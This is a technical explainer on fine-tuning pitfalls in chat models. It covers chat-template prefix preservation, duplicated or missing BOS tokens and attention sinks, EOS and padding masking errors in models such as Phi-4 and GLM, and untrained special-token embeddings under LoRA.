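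For reinforcement learning, Hugging Face recommends keeping the tokens that the model generated and never converting them to text and back. The program still parses a copy to see which tool to run, but it adds only the tool's result to the stored tokens. This doesn't help when the agent edits its own history on purpose, for example by replacing old turns with a summary. In that case, the article suggests treating everything up to the last edit as a prompt, with a loss mask of zero. After a long task with many edits, that may leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

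### The patched templates in TRL

TRL replaces the template with a version made for training. Its function `get_training_chat_template` recognizes the stock templates of many common model families, including Qwen, Llama 3, Gemma and gpt-oss. It returns a patched template that is prefix-preserving and contains the markers TRL needs to build a loss mask. If the stock template already meets both requirements, the function returns nothing. According to Hugging Face, TRL makes the substitution automatically for known families in supervised fine-tuning when the developer asks for loss only on the assistant's messages.

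There are two possible repairs for Qwen3. The *Agentic RL* article changes one line so that the empty block stays after a tool result. This restores the prefix for tool messages but leaves the rule that deletes reasoning before the latest user message. TRL's training template also removes that rule and prints a reasoning block in every assistant message, even if the block is empty. It splits a message into reasoning and reply only if both tags are present, because a stray closing tag could otherwise make the template treat part of a reply as reasoning.

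The training template keeps all the reasoning in a multi-turn dataset, as the SmolLM3 team wanted, but the stock Qwen3 template deletes earlier reasoning when people use the finished model. A developer who trains with the first and serves with the second therefore recreates a milder form of the mismatch between training and serving formats. Single-question conversations aren't affected, but in longer ones the model receives histories without the reasoning blocks it saw in training. The developer can avoid this by serving the model with a template that keeps the blocks, or by training on one example per turn with the stock template.

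## Duplicated and missing beginning-of-sequence tokens

Even with a correct template, a sequence can start with the wrong number of BOS tokens. The template can write the token into the string, and the tokenizer can add one while converting the string to IDs. Neither step checks for the other's token, so the sequence gets two if both add one and none if neither does.

| Template writes BOS | Tokenizer adds BOS | BOS tokens | Start of the token list |
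|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 | 128000, 128006, 9125, 128007 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 128000, 128000, 128006, 9125 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1, 518, 25580, 29962 |
| no | no | 0 | 128006, 882, 128007, 198 |

The first two rows show the same Llama 3.1 prompt, which hpsun tokenized in two ways in the forum thread *two BOS token id is right?*. ID 128000 is Llama 3's BOS token, and 128006 and 128007 enclose the role name. The third row, from PyTorch's documentation for the fine-tuning library torchtune, shows Llama 2, whose BOS token has ID 1. The last row shows a fine-tuned Llama 3 model from the research group RLHFlow. ZhaofengWu asked about its absent BOS token in *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*.

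The correct number of beginning-of-sequence (BOS) tokens can be zero, as it is for Qwen. The Pythia models do have a BOS token, but *In-Context Fixation* (2026) notes that their tokenizer doesn't add it automatically.

### How the count goes wrong

Two ordinary lines of code can duplicate the BOS token. The developer calls `apply_chat_template` with `tokenize=False`, which returns the rendered conversation as a string. Llama 3.1's template puts a BOS marker at the start of that string. The developer then passes the string to the tokenizer, which converts the marker to token ID 128000 and adds another 128000 in front, because its `add_special_tokens` option is on by default. The string contains only one marker, so printing it before tokenization doesn't reveal the error.

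Hugging Face recommends setting `add_special_tokens=False` in the second call. Developers can instead set `tokenize=True` in the first call, which renders and tokenizes the conversation without adding a second BOS token.

Fine-tuning code is also prone to duplicating the beginning-of-sequence token. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, irvingjr found the error in a training script and reported that TRL's SFT trainer also turns on `add_special_tokens`. A reviewer noticed the same duplication in *Support llama3 fine-tune* (2024), a proposed addition to the chat model toolkit FastChat.

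The `tokenize=True` remedy works only if the template contains the BOS token. RLHFlow's template does not, so this call returned no BOS token. Its developers explained that Llama 3's original tokenizer had two bugs and that they had fixed only one before training. Two fixes that are each correct alone can also leave a sequence without a BOS token, for example if one person deletes the token from the template and another switches off `add_special_tokens`.

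Even with `add_special_tokens` on, a tokenizer adds only the special tokens that its files specify. In *Is there no BOS token?*, viktoroo encoded the word "test" with the option on. SmolLM2's tokenizer returned only the ID 2129, while Llama 3's returned 128000, the BOS token, and then 1985. Llama 3's base tokenizer originally added no BOS token either, and pcuenq's *Update post-processor to add bos* corrected this. A tester reported there that setting `add_bos_token: true` had not helped, at least in the training program Axolotl, but the corrected file did add the token.

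Extra BOS tokens can appear in the middle of a sequence when a program tokenizes a text in pieces. Cerebras describes this problem in code that splits documents into chunks, and its software prevents it by turning off the tokenizer's default insertion of BOS tokens. An example program for llama.cpp, an engine for running models on personal computers, added a BOS token to every message until ggerganov (2025) corrected it in *simple-chat : fix BOS being added to each message*.

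The number of BOS tokens can therefore differ between training and inference even when both use the same template. llama.cpp normally removes a duplicate BOS token, so a model fine-tuned on two may receive only one at inference. But llama.cpp's *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* describes a case where the removal failed because the program's settings did not match the template, so a model trained correctly on one BOS token would receive two.

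### Why the first token matters

A language model uses many attention heads to collect information for each token from that token and the ones before it. Each head distributes a total weight of 1 over these tokens, even if none of them is useful. Most models learn to put much of this weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *the curious case of the bos token*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token often receives over half of the attention from later positions. It describes a hypothesis that the sink lets a head do nothing when mixing in more information would be harmful.

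Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured how common attention sinks are in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink, compared with 97% in Mistral 7B and 77% in GPT-2 XL. The chat version of Llama 3 8B had almost the same share as the base model, so fine-tuning doesn't normally remove the sink.

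They also trained small models of about 60 million parameters to see where sinks form. Normally, 18% of attention heads had a sink on the first token. When every training sequence started with the same fixed token, the share rose to 74%. When that token came second instead, the sink moved to the second position. A BOS token that starts every training sequence is therefore a natural place for a sink to form.

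A trained model may still form an attention sink without a BOS token. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed BOS from the input of several models and measured the share of attention heads with a sink on the first token.

| Model | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% |

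In the Llama models, the drop was almost entirely in the first two layers. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is never mixed with that of other tokens. Early layers detect and amplify this, which turns whatever token comes first into a sink. Mistral was trained with a sliding window, which limits each token to attending to a short stretch of preceding text. Peng and colleagues argue that Mistral therefore never learned to build a sink from position and relies on the BOS embedding.

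A doubled BOS token creates a second attention sink. Gu, Pang and colleagues prove that identical tokens at the start of a sequence have identical internal states in models such as Llama, which encode the distance between tokens instead of each token's absolute position. The first BOS token attends only to itself, and the second averages two copies of the same information, so both get the same result in every layer.

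A short calculation shows what this does to the rest of the text. Suppose a head gives weight w to a single BOS token and 1 − w to everything else. If the second BOS token attracts attention as strongly as the first, the weight left for everything else is

(1 − w) / (1 + w)

With w = 0.5, the share for the actual text falls from a half to a third. The formula is only approximate because the two BOS tokens are at slightly different distances from later tokens.

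### What the extra or missing token costs

Peng and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text that followed different numbers of BOS tokens. They used 1,024 samples of web text, each cut to at most 64 tokens, and left the repeated BOS tokens out of the loss so that the scores reflected only predictions of the text itself.

| Model | No BOS | One BOS | Two BOS | Eight BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
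| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.79 | 2.66 | 2.68 | 2.93 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.32 | 3.22 | 3.27 | 3.92 |

Because the loss is an average logarithm, an increase of 0.02 means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 2%. Doubling BOS therefore lowered this probability by about 2% in the larger model and 5% in the smaller one, while omitting BOS lowered it by about 12% and 10%, respectively. Mistral's loss was slightly lower without BOS, at 2.39 compared with 2.44, even though the model lost nearly all its attention sinks.

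These figures probably overstate how much a missing BOS token hurts performance in ordinary use. BOS marks the start of a text, which helps the model most when it predicts the first few words, and those make up a large part of a 64-token sample. The samples were also plain web text, not chat prompts, and the experiment included no fine-tuning.

A model can also do without BOS if it is trained without it. Peng and colleagues trained two models of about 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, one with BOS and one without. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, they scored 59.1% and 59.0% respectively. A missing BOS token therefore seems to do damage because the model was trained with it.

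### Reports from Gemma and Llama 3

Much of the practical advice about BOS comes from Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (March 2024) reports that developers must add BOS when they fine-tune Google's Gemma. It shows different loss curves for training with and without the token, but the text gives no numbers and reports no tests of the finished models.

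The same post compared Gemma's replies to a knock-knock joke under different prompt formats.

| Prompt format | Gemma's reply |
|---|---|
| Correct format | "Gemma who?" |
| No BOS | "Knock knock." |
| BOS, but no line break after the assistant header | "Sure, here is the complete response:" |
| BOS, but the word "model" after the end-of-turn marker | "Gemma what?" |

Without BOS, the model repeated the joke's opening line instead of answering it. But a missing line break also spoiled the reply, so one prompt isn't enough to show that BOS matters more than other details of the format. Gemma's documentation says BOS should appear only once, at the beginning, and warns that forgetting special tokens may significantly affect quality.

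The person who tested Llama 3's corrected base tokenizer reported that the loss was high and the gradient infinite until the tokenizer added BOS. This effect is much larger than the one Peng and colleagues measured, and an infinite gradient is easy to notice. The missing BOS may not have been the only cause, because Llama 3's base model also has special tokens with untrained embeddings, which can cause gradient problems by themselves.

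Another user reported that adding BOS while fine-tuning the 8B base model lowered the loss by a small but significant margin. The user repeated the comparison with many random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but had added BOS to both the prompts and the answers. If the BOS token in each answer counted toward the loss, the model could soon predict it almost perfectly, which would lower the average loss without improving predictions of the other tokens. For example, adding one such token to a 50-token answer with an average loss of 1.00 lowers the average to 0.98. A fair comparison would score the same tokens in both runs.

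### Does a doubled BOS token ruin a fine-tune?

In the 2024 conference talk *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama, & Phi 3*, Daniel Han of Unsloth warned that two BOS tokens will "ruin your fine tune" by lowering accuracy at inference. He attributes this to the model training on two BOS tokens and then receiving one. He names Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma but gives no measurements. AIGUYCONTENT posted a similar warning from llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, that a duplicate "will likely reduce response quality".

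Others who encountered the error saw little harm. A participant in hpsun's thread noticed no clear effect on performance, although the extra token made it harder to build a custom loss mask. In a similar thread by kz919 about Llama 3.2 11B Vision, someone replied that the duplicate doesn't seem to affect quality much. These are impressions rather than benchmark results, but they agree with the small rise in loss that Peng and colleagues measured when Llama models received two BOS tokens.

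A doubled BOS token can still change the output a great deal. In one inference framework, it made Llama 3.1 write entirely different text than it did in Hugging Face's software, even though both always chose the most probable token. The additional attention sink is a more likely cause than the one given in the bug report, a one-place shift in every token's position, because Llama encodes only the distances between tokens, which the shift doesn't change. The different text isn't necessarily worse, since a tiny change in probability can alter one word, which then affects every later word.

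Han's argument applies only if training and inference use different numbers of BOS tokens. If both use two, the model's inputs begin the same way each time, and it can adapt to the extra sink during training. None of these sources measures this case, but there is little reason to expect serious damage.

None of them measures Han's case either, in which a model trains on two BOS tokens and receives one at inference. The effect may well be small for Llama, because the model saw single-BOS prompts throughout its original training and fine-tuning is short by comparison. The closest evidence comes from RLHFlow, which trained its reward model (a model that scores other models' replies) without BOS and normally removes BOS when serving it. Its developers said that including BOS changed the reward model's accuracy by less than 1%.

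For Llama, the measurements give more reason to worry about a missing BOS token than a doubled one. They don't settle the question for Gemma, for which Unsloth's evidence is a loss curve without numbers and one joke. Software for Gemma still has to set correctly whether the token is added. In April 2026, *convert : set "add bos" == True for Gemma 4* (ggerganov, 2026) changed llama.cpp's conversion program so that Gemma 4 models would receive it.

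## End-of-sequence and padding errors

A wrong number of BOS tokens often has little visible effect. End-of-sequence errors are easier to notice because the fine-tuned model keeps writing after its answer or stops before finishing it.

An inference program uses a language model to generate one token at a time, appending each to the text. It stops when the new token is on its list of stop tokens or when the text reaches a length limit. The model has no separate mechanism for ending a reply. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical description of these systems, adds the rule that only padding can follow an EOS token. A chat model doesn't have to learn this rule, because the program generates nothing after a stop token.

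The model does have to learn to write the end token, and it learns this the way it learns any other word. The token must appear after the reply in the training text, and the loss mask must be one at that position. In the fourteen-token example, this is row 13. Write p for the probability that the model gives the end token at a supervised position, and z for the score from which it computes p. The gradient of that position's loss with respect to z is

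- p − 1 if the next token is the end token
- p if the next token is anything else

Training moves z in the opposite direction, so only supervised end tokens raise it. All other supervised tokens lower it, but only slightly in the middle of a sentence, where p is close to zero. If the data has no supervised end tokens, the model can stop only because of what it learned in earlier training. A chat model may retain that behavior through a short fine-tune, but a base model never learned to end a chat turn.

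### From the chance of stopping to the length of a reply

Suppose a request needs one sentence, and the model stops after each sentence with the same probability q. The chance that the reply has exactly n sentences is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ · q, and the average length is 1/q sentences.

| Chance of stopping after each sentence | Average length | Replies longer than 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 sentences | practically none |
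| 0.50 | 2 sentences | practically none |
| 0.02 | 50 sentences | 13% |

The calculation assumes that the program samples from the model's probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so the model stops only if the end token is the most probable one. A model that gives the end token a probability of 0.3 would run to the length limit if some other token always had a higher probability.

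A much smaller error can make a model stop too early, because it could write the end token at any position. If the probability of wrongly writing it is 0.0005 at each token, 39% of replies that should be 1,000 tokens long will end early.

A model trained with correct loss masks can still produce outputs that are too short or too long. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captions, reviews earlier findings that translation models gave too much probability to short outputs and stopped early, while image models fine-tuned on long captions kept writing after they had covered everything in the picture. A model that rambles may therefore have learned to do so from long-winded data, and its end tokens may be fine.

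### Replies with no end token

The simplest fault is training text in which nothing marks the end of a reply. The first version of Vicuna, an early chat model built on Llama, had a weak form of this problem. That version, from March 30, 2023, separated messages with "###" followed by "Human:" or "Assistant:". According to FastChat's release notes, version 1.1 replaced this separator with Llama's EOS token on April 12, which made it easier to decide when to stop generating and improved compatibility with other libraries.

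"###" is ordinary text, so software had to search the output for it. A program that waited for EOS would have let the model go on to write the next human message. "###" also starts a Markdown heading, so a program that stopped at it could cut off a reply containing one.

The same release also fixed the fine-tuning loss computation "for better model quality". The release notes don't include scores or a description of the fault, so we can't tell how much either change helped. Adding EOS to the training text didn't fully fix the problem. Two days later, *Fix special tokens (otherwise model will not stop appropriately)* (nmuendler, 2023) corrected three lines in the 7B model's files.

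Training programs usually truncate examples at a maximum length, and truncating on the right removes the end of the last reply, including its end token. This doesn't train the model to stop at the cut, but the model loses one example of stopping. Only long conversations are affected. If 30% of the examples exceed the limit, the model learns to end a final reply only from the other 70%. A program that appends an end token after truncating does more direct harm, because it trains the model to stop in the middle of a sentence.

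In reinforcement learning, a model's reply can hit the length limit in the middle of a task and stop without an end-of-turn token. Prime Intellect's library adds the missing token before the next message to keep the conversation well-formed, and sets its loss mask to zero so that the model isn't trained on a token it didn't generate.

### Padding with the end token

Many tokenizers have no padding token, but a batch of examples with different lengths needs one. A common solution is to reuse EOS as padding with the line `tokenizer.pad_token = tokenizer.eos_token`. This is harmless unless the collator, which assembles examples into batches, sets the label to -100 wherever it finds the padding token's ID. Real EOS tokens have the same ID, so their labels are set to -100 too.

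The table continues the earlier Qwen example, with two padding tokens after the fourteen original tokens. EOS in this case is the end-of-turn token.

| Position | Token | Label with separate padding token | Label with EOS as padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "Hello" | 9707 | 9707 |
| 12 | " user" | 1196 | 1196 |
| 13 | end-of-turn marker | 151645 | -100 |
| 14 | line break | -100 | -100 |
| 15 | padding | -100 | -100 |
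| 16 | padding | -100 | -100 |

Only row 13 changes, and it changes in every example, including those that need no padding. Moving the padding to the left doesn't help, because the collator identifies padding by token ID. The developer can choose a different padding token or have the collator find the padding from the attention mask, which is zero at padding positions.

*Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoided padding with EOS as a precaution, arguing that otherwise "the model would never learn when to stop generating text". It used a reserved token instead or, for Llama 2 and Mistral, the unknown token. The paper did not test padding with EOS.

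In January 2024, GitHub user antmaiorino reported that a Llama 2 model, fine-tuned to replace personal details with placeholders, almost never produced EOS and ran to the maximum length. The training notebook contained the line that reuses EOS for padding, but the examples also began with a duplicate BOS token. Training worked only after antmaiorino fixed both problems. With just one fix, either the model still generated endless text or the loss fell to zero after a few batches. The report gives some evidence for the padding explanation but doesn't separate the effect of padding from that of the duplicate BOS token.

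The opposite mistake is to include EOS padding in the loss. An autoregressive chat model then learns to repeat EOS, which is mostly harmless because generation ends at the first one. Diffusion language models are more vulnerable because they fill a fixed number of blank positions in any order, so they can place an EOS near the end before writing the answer.

*VoidPadding* (2026) proves that this can happen. Let F(m) be the share of training replies with at most m tokens. In the padded data, position i contains EOS with probability F(i − 1). If the model's predictions match these frequencies, EOS is the most probable token at every position where F(i − 1) exceeds one half. For example, if most training replies have 200 tokens or fewer, EOS will be the most probable token from position 201 onward, even for a request that needs a long answer.

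*BackPlay* (2026) describes such early endings in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, when training pads short replies to 1,024 tokens. It addresses them by training the model on only the first 16 EOS tokens after each reply and leaving the rest visible as context. *VoidPadding* instead gives padding its own token, so that EOS marks only the end of the answer.

### Masks that end one token early

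The end token can also lose its label even when padding is correct. The template adds this token after the message's content, so a loss mask that covers only the content leaves it out.

The end token can be left out of the loss because of where the template's code writes it. Cohere's stock template writes the end-of-turn token after the code that handles each role, outside the assistant's part. Hugging Face's training version moves the token into each role's part and marks the whole assistant part, including the end token, for the loss. In the training program Axolotl, two settings control whether the loss includes the end token. A proposed change on GitHub lists them as `include_end`, which is on by default, and `train_on_eos`, which can restrict this further.

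Printing the labels shows whether the end-of-turn marker is masked. *Agent support*, a guide for the training program Swift, gives a correct example with two tool calls. Its labels contain, in order, 233 masked tokens for the prompt, the model's calls, 45 masked tokens for the tools' results, and the answer, with the end-of-turn marker left unmasked.

Wen and colleagues report that Amazon's checks found a loss-mask error in one training framework's support for GLM-5.3-Flash, a model released in 2026. The mask excluded the end token of each reply, so training never taught the model to stop. The loss still fell as usual because the rest of each conversation remained supervised. They tested the model on three frameworks but don't say which one had the error or how a model trained this way behaved.

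The design of GLM's template probably contributed. In *feat(glm): make next-message role marker trainable after assistant turns*, hallerite (2026) explains that the templates of the earlier GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 have no end token inside the assistant's message. Generation stops when the model writes the marker that opens the next message, and this marker differs between user messages and tool results. Prime Intellect's software assigned the marker to the next speaker, so a mask for the assistant's tokens excluded it. Only the last assistant message in each conversation got a supervised end token, because a fallback appended EOS to it.

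A GLM-Air model that the team had fine-tuned this way for 250 steps showed the effect clearly. In some attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, it wrote between 50 and 283 tool calls in a single turn. Training had not taught it to stop after a call and let the tool run, so it wrote another call. It made more than one call in 26% of its turns and solved 25.0% of the problems on average. The median size of the largest burst of calls in each attempt was 35 for successful attempts and 55 for failed ones.

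These numbers don't show how many problems the model failed because of the mask fault, since hard problems may lead to both more calls and more failures. The correction changed the loss mask for the marker but not the tokens. hallerite expected fewer repeated calls and a higher score after retraining but gave no results. The correction depends on the default settings. If a developer asks for loss only on messages with the assistant role, the software still excludes the marker, because it belongs to the next message.

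### Phi-4 and the wrong stop token

A model can generate the correct end token and still run on if the inference software is set to stop at a different one. Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter chat model, has a template that closes each message with an end-of-turn token (ID 100265), but its tokenizer used the end-of-text token (ID 100257), which marks the end of a document, for BOS, EOS and padding.

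Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) reported the error on January 10, 2025. Daniel Han had found it when Unsloth tested the model and saw two end tokens in a row. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, the developer Simon Willison says the bug explained the stray end-of-turn markers he had seen in his own experiments. Unsloth changed the EOS token to the end-of-turn token and the padding token to one of the unused entries that Microsoft had added to round up the vocabulary size.

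Unsloth warned that the old padding setting could cause endless generation after fine-tuning, because masking the padding would also mask EOS. Whether this happens depends on how the developer formats the data. Phi-4's own template ends replies with the end-of-turn token, which has a different ID from the old padding token, so masking the padding doesn't mask it. The problem arises when a script appends the declared EOS to each reply, or when someone corrects EOS and then sets the padding token to the same value.

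The benchmark evidence for the fix is mixed, and none of the scores measures whether the model stops. Unsloth reported that its version scored as well as or better than Microsoft's on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. A Hacker News reader compared leaderboard entries and found higher scores with the corrected tokenizer and template on IFEval and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, but much lower scores on three other benchmarks, including the maths test MATH. Han suggested that the entry with the better maths score had run without the chat template. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of the fix with the effect of using a template at all.

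Microsoft ran its own tests before accepting the changes. In Hugging Face's *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, a Microsoft employee said that the model was fine-tuned with the end-of-turn token but had also seen the end-of-text token in pretraining. Microsoft's original *generation_config.json* listed both as stop tokens, so software that read it would stop at either. The accepted fix kept only the end-of-turn token.

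| Version | Declared EOS | Stop tokens in the generation settings |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | end-of-text | end-of-text and end-of-turn |
| After the 2025 fix | end-of-turn | end-of-turn |
| Later proposal | end-of-turn | end-of-text and end-of-turn |

The proposal in the last row came from a later correction on Phi-4's model page, which reports that the fixed model sometimes answered correctly and then produced unrelated text up to the length limit. After the sentence "The capital of France is Paris.", the model gave the end-of-text token a probability of 0.72 and the end-of-turn token 0.27. Generation therefore stops there 99% of the time when both tokens are on the stop list. When only the end-of-turn token is listed, generation stops there 27% of the time with sampling and never with greedy decoding. Restoring the end-of-text token to the stop list fixed the problem in each engine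 tested.

Such settings also remain in use after a fix is released. In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time* on Hugging Face, a user complained that Microsoft had taken almost a month to apply Unsloth's changes, and that many people would keep the faulty copies they had already downloaded.

### Telling the faults apart

The text after the answer often indicates which fault is present.

| Symptom | Likely cause |
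|---|---|
| The answer continues or repeats up to the length limit, with no end token | the end token was absent or masked in training |
| An end marker appears after the answer | the model wrote an end token that the software did not stop at |
| The word "user" or a new question follows the answer | the model passed the end of its turn and began the next one |
| Many tool calls in one turn | the token that hands over to the tool was masked |

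The third symptom can be puzzling because many programs hide special tokens when they display text. Phi-4 wrote the end-of-text token, a turn-opening marker, the word "user" and a separator. The program removed the three special tokens and left a lone "user". Printing the output with special tokens included shows where the turn should have ended.

A visible end marker isn't always a special token. A post on the Hugging Face forum describes a Llama model, fine-tuned to translate code, that wrote a misspelled end-of-text marker after a correct answer and then repeated the answer until it reached the length limit. Llama's vocabulary has no such token, so the model was spelling out the marker in ordinary tokens, which a stop list of token IDs would not match.

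Adding a token to the stop list takes seconds, but it only helps if the model already writes that token. If the model never learned to write an end token, the developer has to correct the labels and train again. Lowering the length limit only shortens the excess text. In Hugging Face's *Model can't stop from explaining itself*, a user asked for a single category and got "Customer Service", followed by the start of some follow-up questions that a 20-token limit cut off.

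## Special tokens whose embeddings were never trained

A fine-tuned model can keep generating past the end of its answers even when every training reply has an end-of-turn token, the loss mask includes that token and the inference program stops at it. The cause may be that the token's row in the embedding table or the output table was never trained.

### How a token stays unlearned

Developers often reserve vocabulary entries so that they can add special tokens later without enlarging the embedding tables. Llama 3 has 251 of these entries. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched many open models for poorly trained tokens. They found 1,542 untrained special tokens in Jamba, which has a vocabulary of 65,536 entries. Its only trained special token was the start-of-text token.

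Chat markers can also be untrained in a base model. A base model and its chat version usually share a vocabulary, but the markers may not appear in the training data until the developers train on conversations. Since Qwen2.5, all Qwen model types have shared one vocabulary with 22 special tokens, 11 of them for vision, so a text-only model includes vision tokens that probably appeared rarely, if at all, in its training data.

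Finally, a developer can add a new token just before fine-tuning. The library then enlarges both tables and fills the new rows with starting values.

### Which rows the gradient reaches

Write wⱼ for the output row of token j and h for the hidden state, the vector that the model computes from the text so far. The token's score is wⱼ · h, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities pⱼ. At a supervised position, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the row is

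∂L/∂wⱼ = (pⱼ − 1[j = target]) · h

The bracketed term is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others. As with the end token's score, each training step therefore raises the target's score and lowers the rest. For example, suppose a token has a probability of 0.01, the learning rate is 0.001 and the hidden state has a squared length of 100. One step of plain gradient descent raises the token's score by about 0.1 if it is the target and lowers it by 0.001 if it isn't. If a token is never the target, these steps only lower its score, and the decreases shrink as its probability approaches zero.

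The embedding table works differently because the model uses only the embeddings of tokens in the input, so an unused token's embedding gets no gradient. It keeps its starting value, or shrinks toward zero if the training program applies weight decay, as many do.

The table shows how response-only fine-tuning affects three tokens if the model from the fourteen-token example has separate tables and all its weights are trainable.

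| Token | Embedding | Output row |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-opening marker (rows 1 and 8) | trained, because the reply's predictions depend on it | only pushed down |
| End-of-turn marker (rows 6 and 13) | trained through row 6 | raised at row 13 |
| Unused reserved token | unchanged, apart from weight decay | only pushed down |

The turn-opening marker's low score does no harm because the application supplies that marker. The model has to generate the end-of-turn marker itself, so that marker needs a trained output row as well as a trained input embedding.

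Some models use the same table for input embeddings and output weights. Each row then receives the sum of the gradients from both uses. Even an unused token's embedding changes, because every supervised position pushes its output score down. Initializing a new token's row also sets both its input embedding and its output weights, as *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) notes for two such models.

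### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo use this difference between the tables to detect untrained embeddings. For models with separate tables, they look for embeddings with a small length. For models with a shared table, the downward pushes move all unused rows in a similar direction, so they average the rows of some tokens known to be unused and look for other rows that point the same way.

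They then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens by giving the model repetitive prompts in which it should repeat the token. A token counts as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt. To check the 2% cutoff, they also run this test on nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo, whose training data is public. They find 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were in the most suspicious 2%.

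| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

Most undertrained tokens are ordinary tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J. A tokenizer's vocabulary is often built from a different sample of text than the model's training data, so a string that is common in the first may be rare in the second. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer, while Pythia's developers used the same dataset for the tokenizer and the model. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, but one has four times as many undertrained tokens as the other, so a developer can't tell from the tokenizer alone which tokens a model has learned.

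A normal embedding length does not prove that a model can produce its end-of-turn token, because a model can learn to take a token as input without learning to output it. Jamba's start-of-text token clearly occurred in training, yet the model never gave it a probability above about one in 100 million. Embedding length also depends on how the developers applied weight decay. Unused embeddings in Pythia are small but not close to zero, because its training code applied the decay only to weights in use.

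### The Llama 3 base model

The best-known case in fine-tuning came in April 2024, just after Meta released Llama 3. Unsloth's *Finetune Llama 3* (2024) reported 287 untrained tokens in the base model, including the reserved tokens, the end-of-turn token and the two tokens that enclose the role name. Llama 3's chat template adds the end-of-turn and role-name tokens to every message, so anyone who fine-tuned the base model with this template had untrained tokens in every message of the training data.

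In his 2024 talk, Han showed that some of the embeddings were zero and said Meta's team had done this deliberately. He warned that the gradients would become NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation), which ruins the run. He didn't explain how the zeros lead to NaN. The chat version doesn't have this problem because Meta trained it on the markers, so Han's main advice was to use the chat template only with the chat model.

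For developers who need the base model, Unsloth recommended setting the untrained rows to the mean of the trained ones, a remedy it credits to a user called Geronimo. It warned against including the untrained rows in the mean because their zeros would bias it. They would, but only slightly here, since including 287 zero rows out of 128,256 shortens the mean by 0.2% and doesn't change its direction.

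Han and Han (2024), in *Qwen 2.5 Coder Fine-tuning*, report that both ChatML markers are untrained in Qwen2.5's base models. They plotted a projection of the embeddings and found that the two markers move apart only in the chat version. NaN gradients would make the fault easy to notice, but the post mentions none for Qwen, so a developer may get no warning.

### Why LoRA makes it worse

Full fine-tuning can repair untrained rows because the special tokens appear in every example. LoRA usually can't, because it trains only small added matrices (adapters) and leaves the embedding and output tables frozen. According to Hugging Face, other layers, such as the output table, train alongside the adapter only if the developer lists them in the `modules_to_save` setting.

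The adapters can partly work around a frozen embedding. An untrained vector that always appears at the start of a turn is still a signal that the inner layers can learn to respond to. If two markers have the same embedding, the model has to use the preceding text to tell them apart.

A frozen output row is harder to work around, because the adapters can change h but not wⱼ. Suppose the end-of-turn row is the mean of k other rows. Its score is then the mean of those k tokens' scores, whatever h is. Since the exponential function in softmax is convex, the token's probability can never exceed

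1 / (k + 1)

Tokens with identical output embeddings always get the same probability as each other. The table shows how these limits apply to a model like Llama 3 when its output embeddings are frozen.

| Frozen output row of the end-of-turn token | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| Mean of all 127,969 trained rows | 0.0008% |
| Zero, like 286 other rows | 0.35% |
| Mean of three existing rows | 25% |
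| Copy of one existing row | 50% |

Setting the row to the overall mean may therefore fix the NaN gradients but still leave a LoRA-trained model unable to stop. This failure barely raises the average loss. At a probability of 0.0008%, the end token's loss is about 11.8, which adds only 0.06 to the average for a 200-token reply.

In a Hugging Face forum question, *Special tokens & Embeddings requries grad?*, a user describes adding special tokens to a 4-bit Gemma 2B model and fine-tuning it with LoRA. The new embeddings stayed unchanged, and the model never generated the new tokens. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) also reports that new tokens worked poorly with LoRA, and its LoRA experiments omitted the separator token used in its full fine-tuning runs.

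### Starting values for new tokens

If the tables are trainable, the starting values affect how fast the model learns new tokens. By default, the Transformers library draws each new row from a very narrow distribution around the mean of all existing rows. This keeps new tokens from disturbing the model at first, since the limit above makes them extremely improbable.

In *Beyond Initialization Loss*, Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) compared more than 20 alternatives. They added 25,600 Hindi tokens to an NVIDIA model with about 30 billion parameters and separate input and output embedding tables, then trained all its weights. The table shows the loss on held-out Hindi text for some of the methods.

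| Starting rows | Before training | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all existing tokens | 13.35 | 5.53 |
| Mean of existing Hindi tokens | 10.88 | 4.74 |
| Predicted by a small neural network | 12.20 | 3.66 |
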